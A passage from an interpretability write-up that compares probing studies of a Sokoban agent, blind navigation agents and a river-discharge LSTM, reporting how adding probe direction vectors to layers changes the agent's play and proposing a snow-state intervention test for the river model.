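| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better in every case, but the random vectors worked surprisingly often. The random vectors' results for the agent's route also varied greatly. In layer 3, they averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With five probes, this means that at least one random probe succeeded on more than 60 per cent of the levels. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The result for boxes in layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

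The edits can also improve play. On 200 levels that require foresight, the agent solved none unless it had extra time to compute. Adding a suitable direction vector let it solve some of them without the extra time. Probes could read box directions from layer 2, but adding the vector for a box's direction there worked no better than adding a random one. An edit to a layer therefore cannot always control what a probe can read from it.

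Like the edits of Giulianelli and colleagues, these show that the agent responds to the probe's directions, but not that it needs them.

### An intervention for the river model

The river study's targets were based only indirectly on measurements of the world, but they represent quantities that exist independently of the network. The Sokoban labels come from the agent's own behaviour. However, both agent studies included a test that the river study lacked.

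| | River LSTM | Blind agents | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Another model's soil water and snow | Floor plans and collisions | The agent's later moves |
| Baseline on raw inputs | None | None | Yes |
| Comparison with less training | None | Untrained LSTM, for maps and transplants | Earlier checkpoints |
| Change to the state | None | Shortened and transplanted memory | Pushes along probe weights |

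Such a test is also possible for rivers. A researcher could pause the LSTM in January, change h and c so that the snow probe reads 10 mm more, and let the network continue with the same weather. If the network uses this quantity as stored snow, predicted discharge should stay much the same during the frost and rise during the thaw. The extra discharge should also total no more than 10 mm of water over the catchment, a limit on the edit's effect that has no equivalent in Sokoban.
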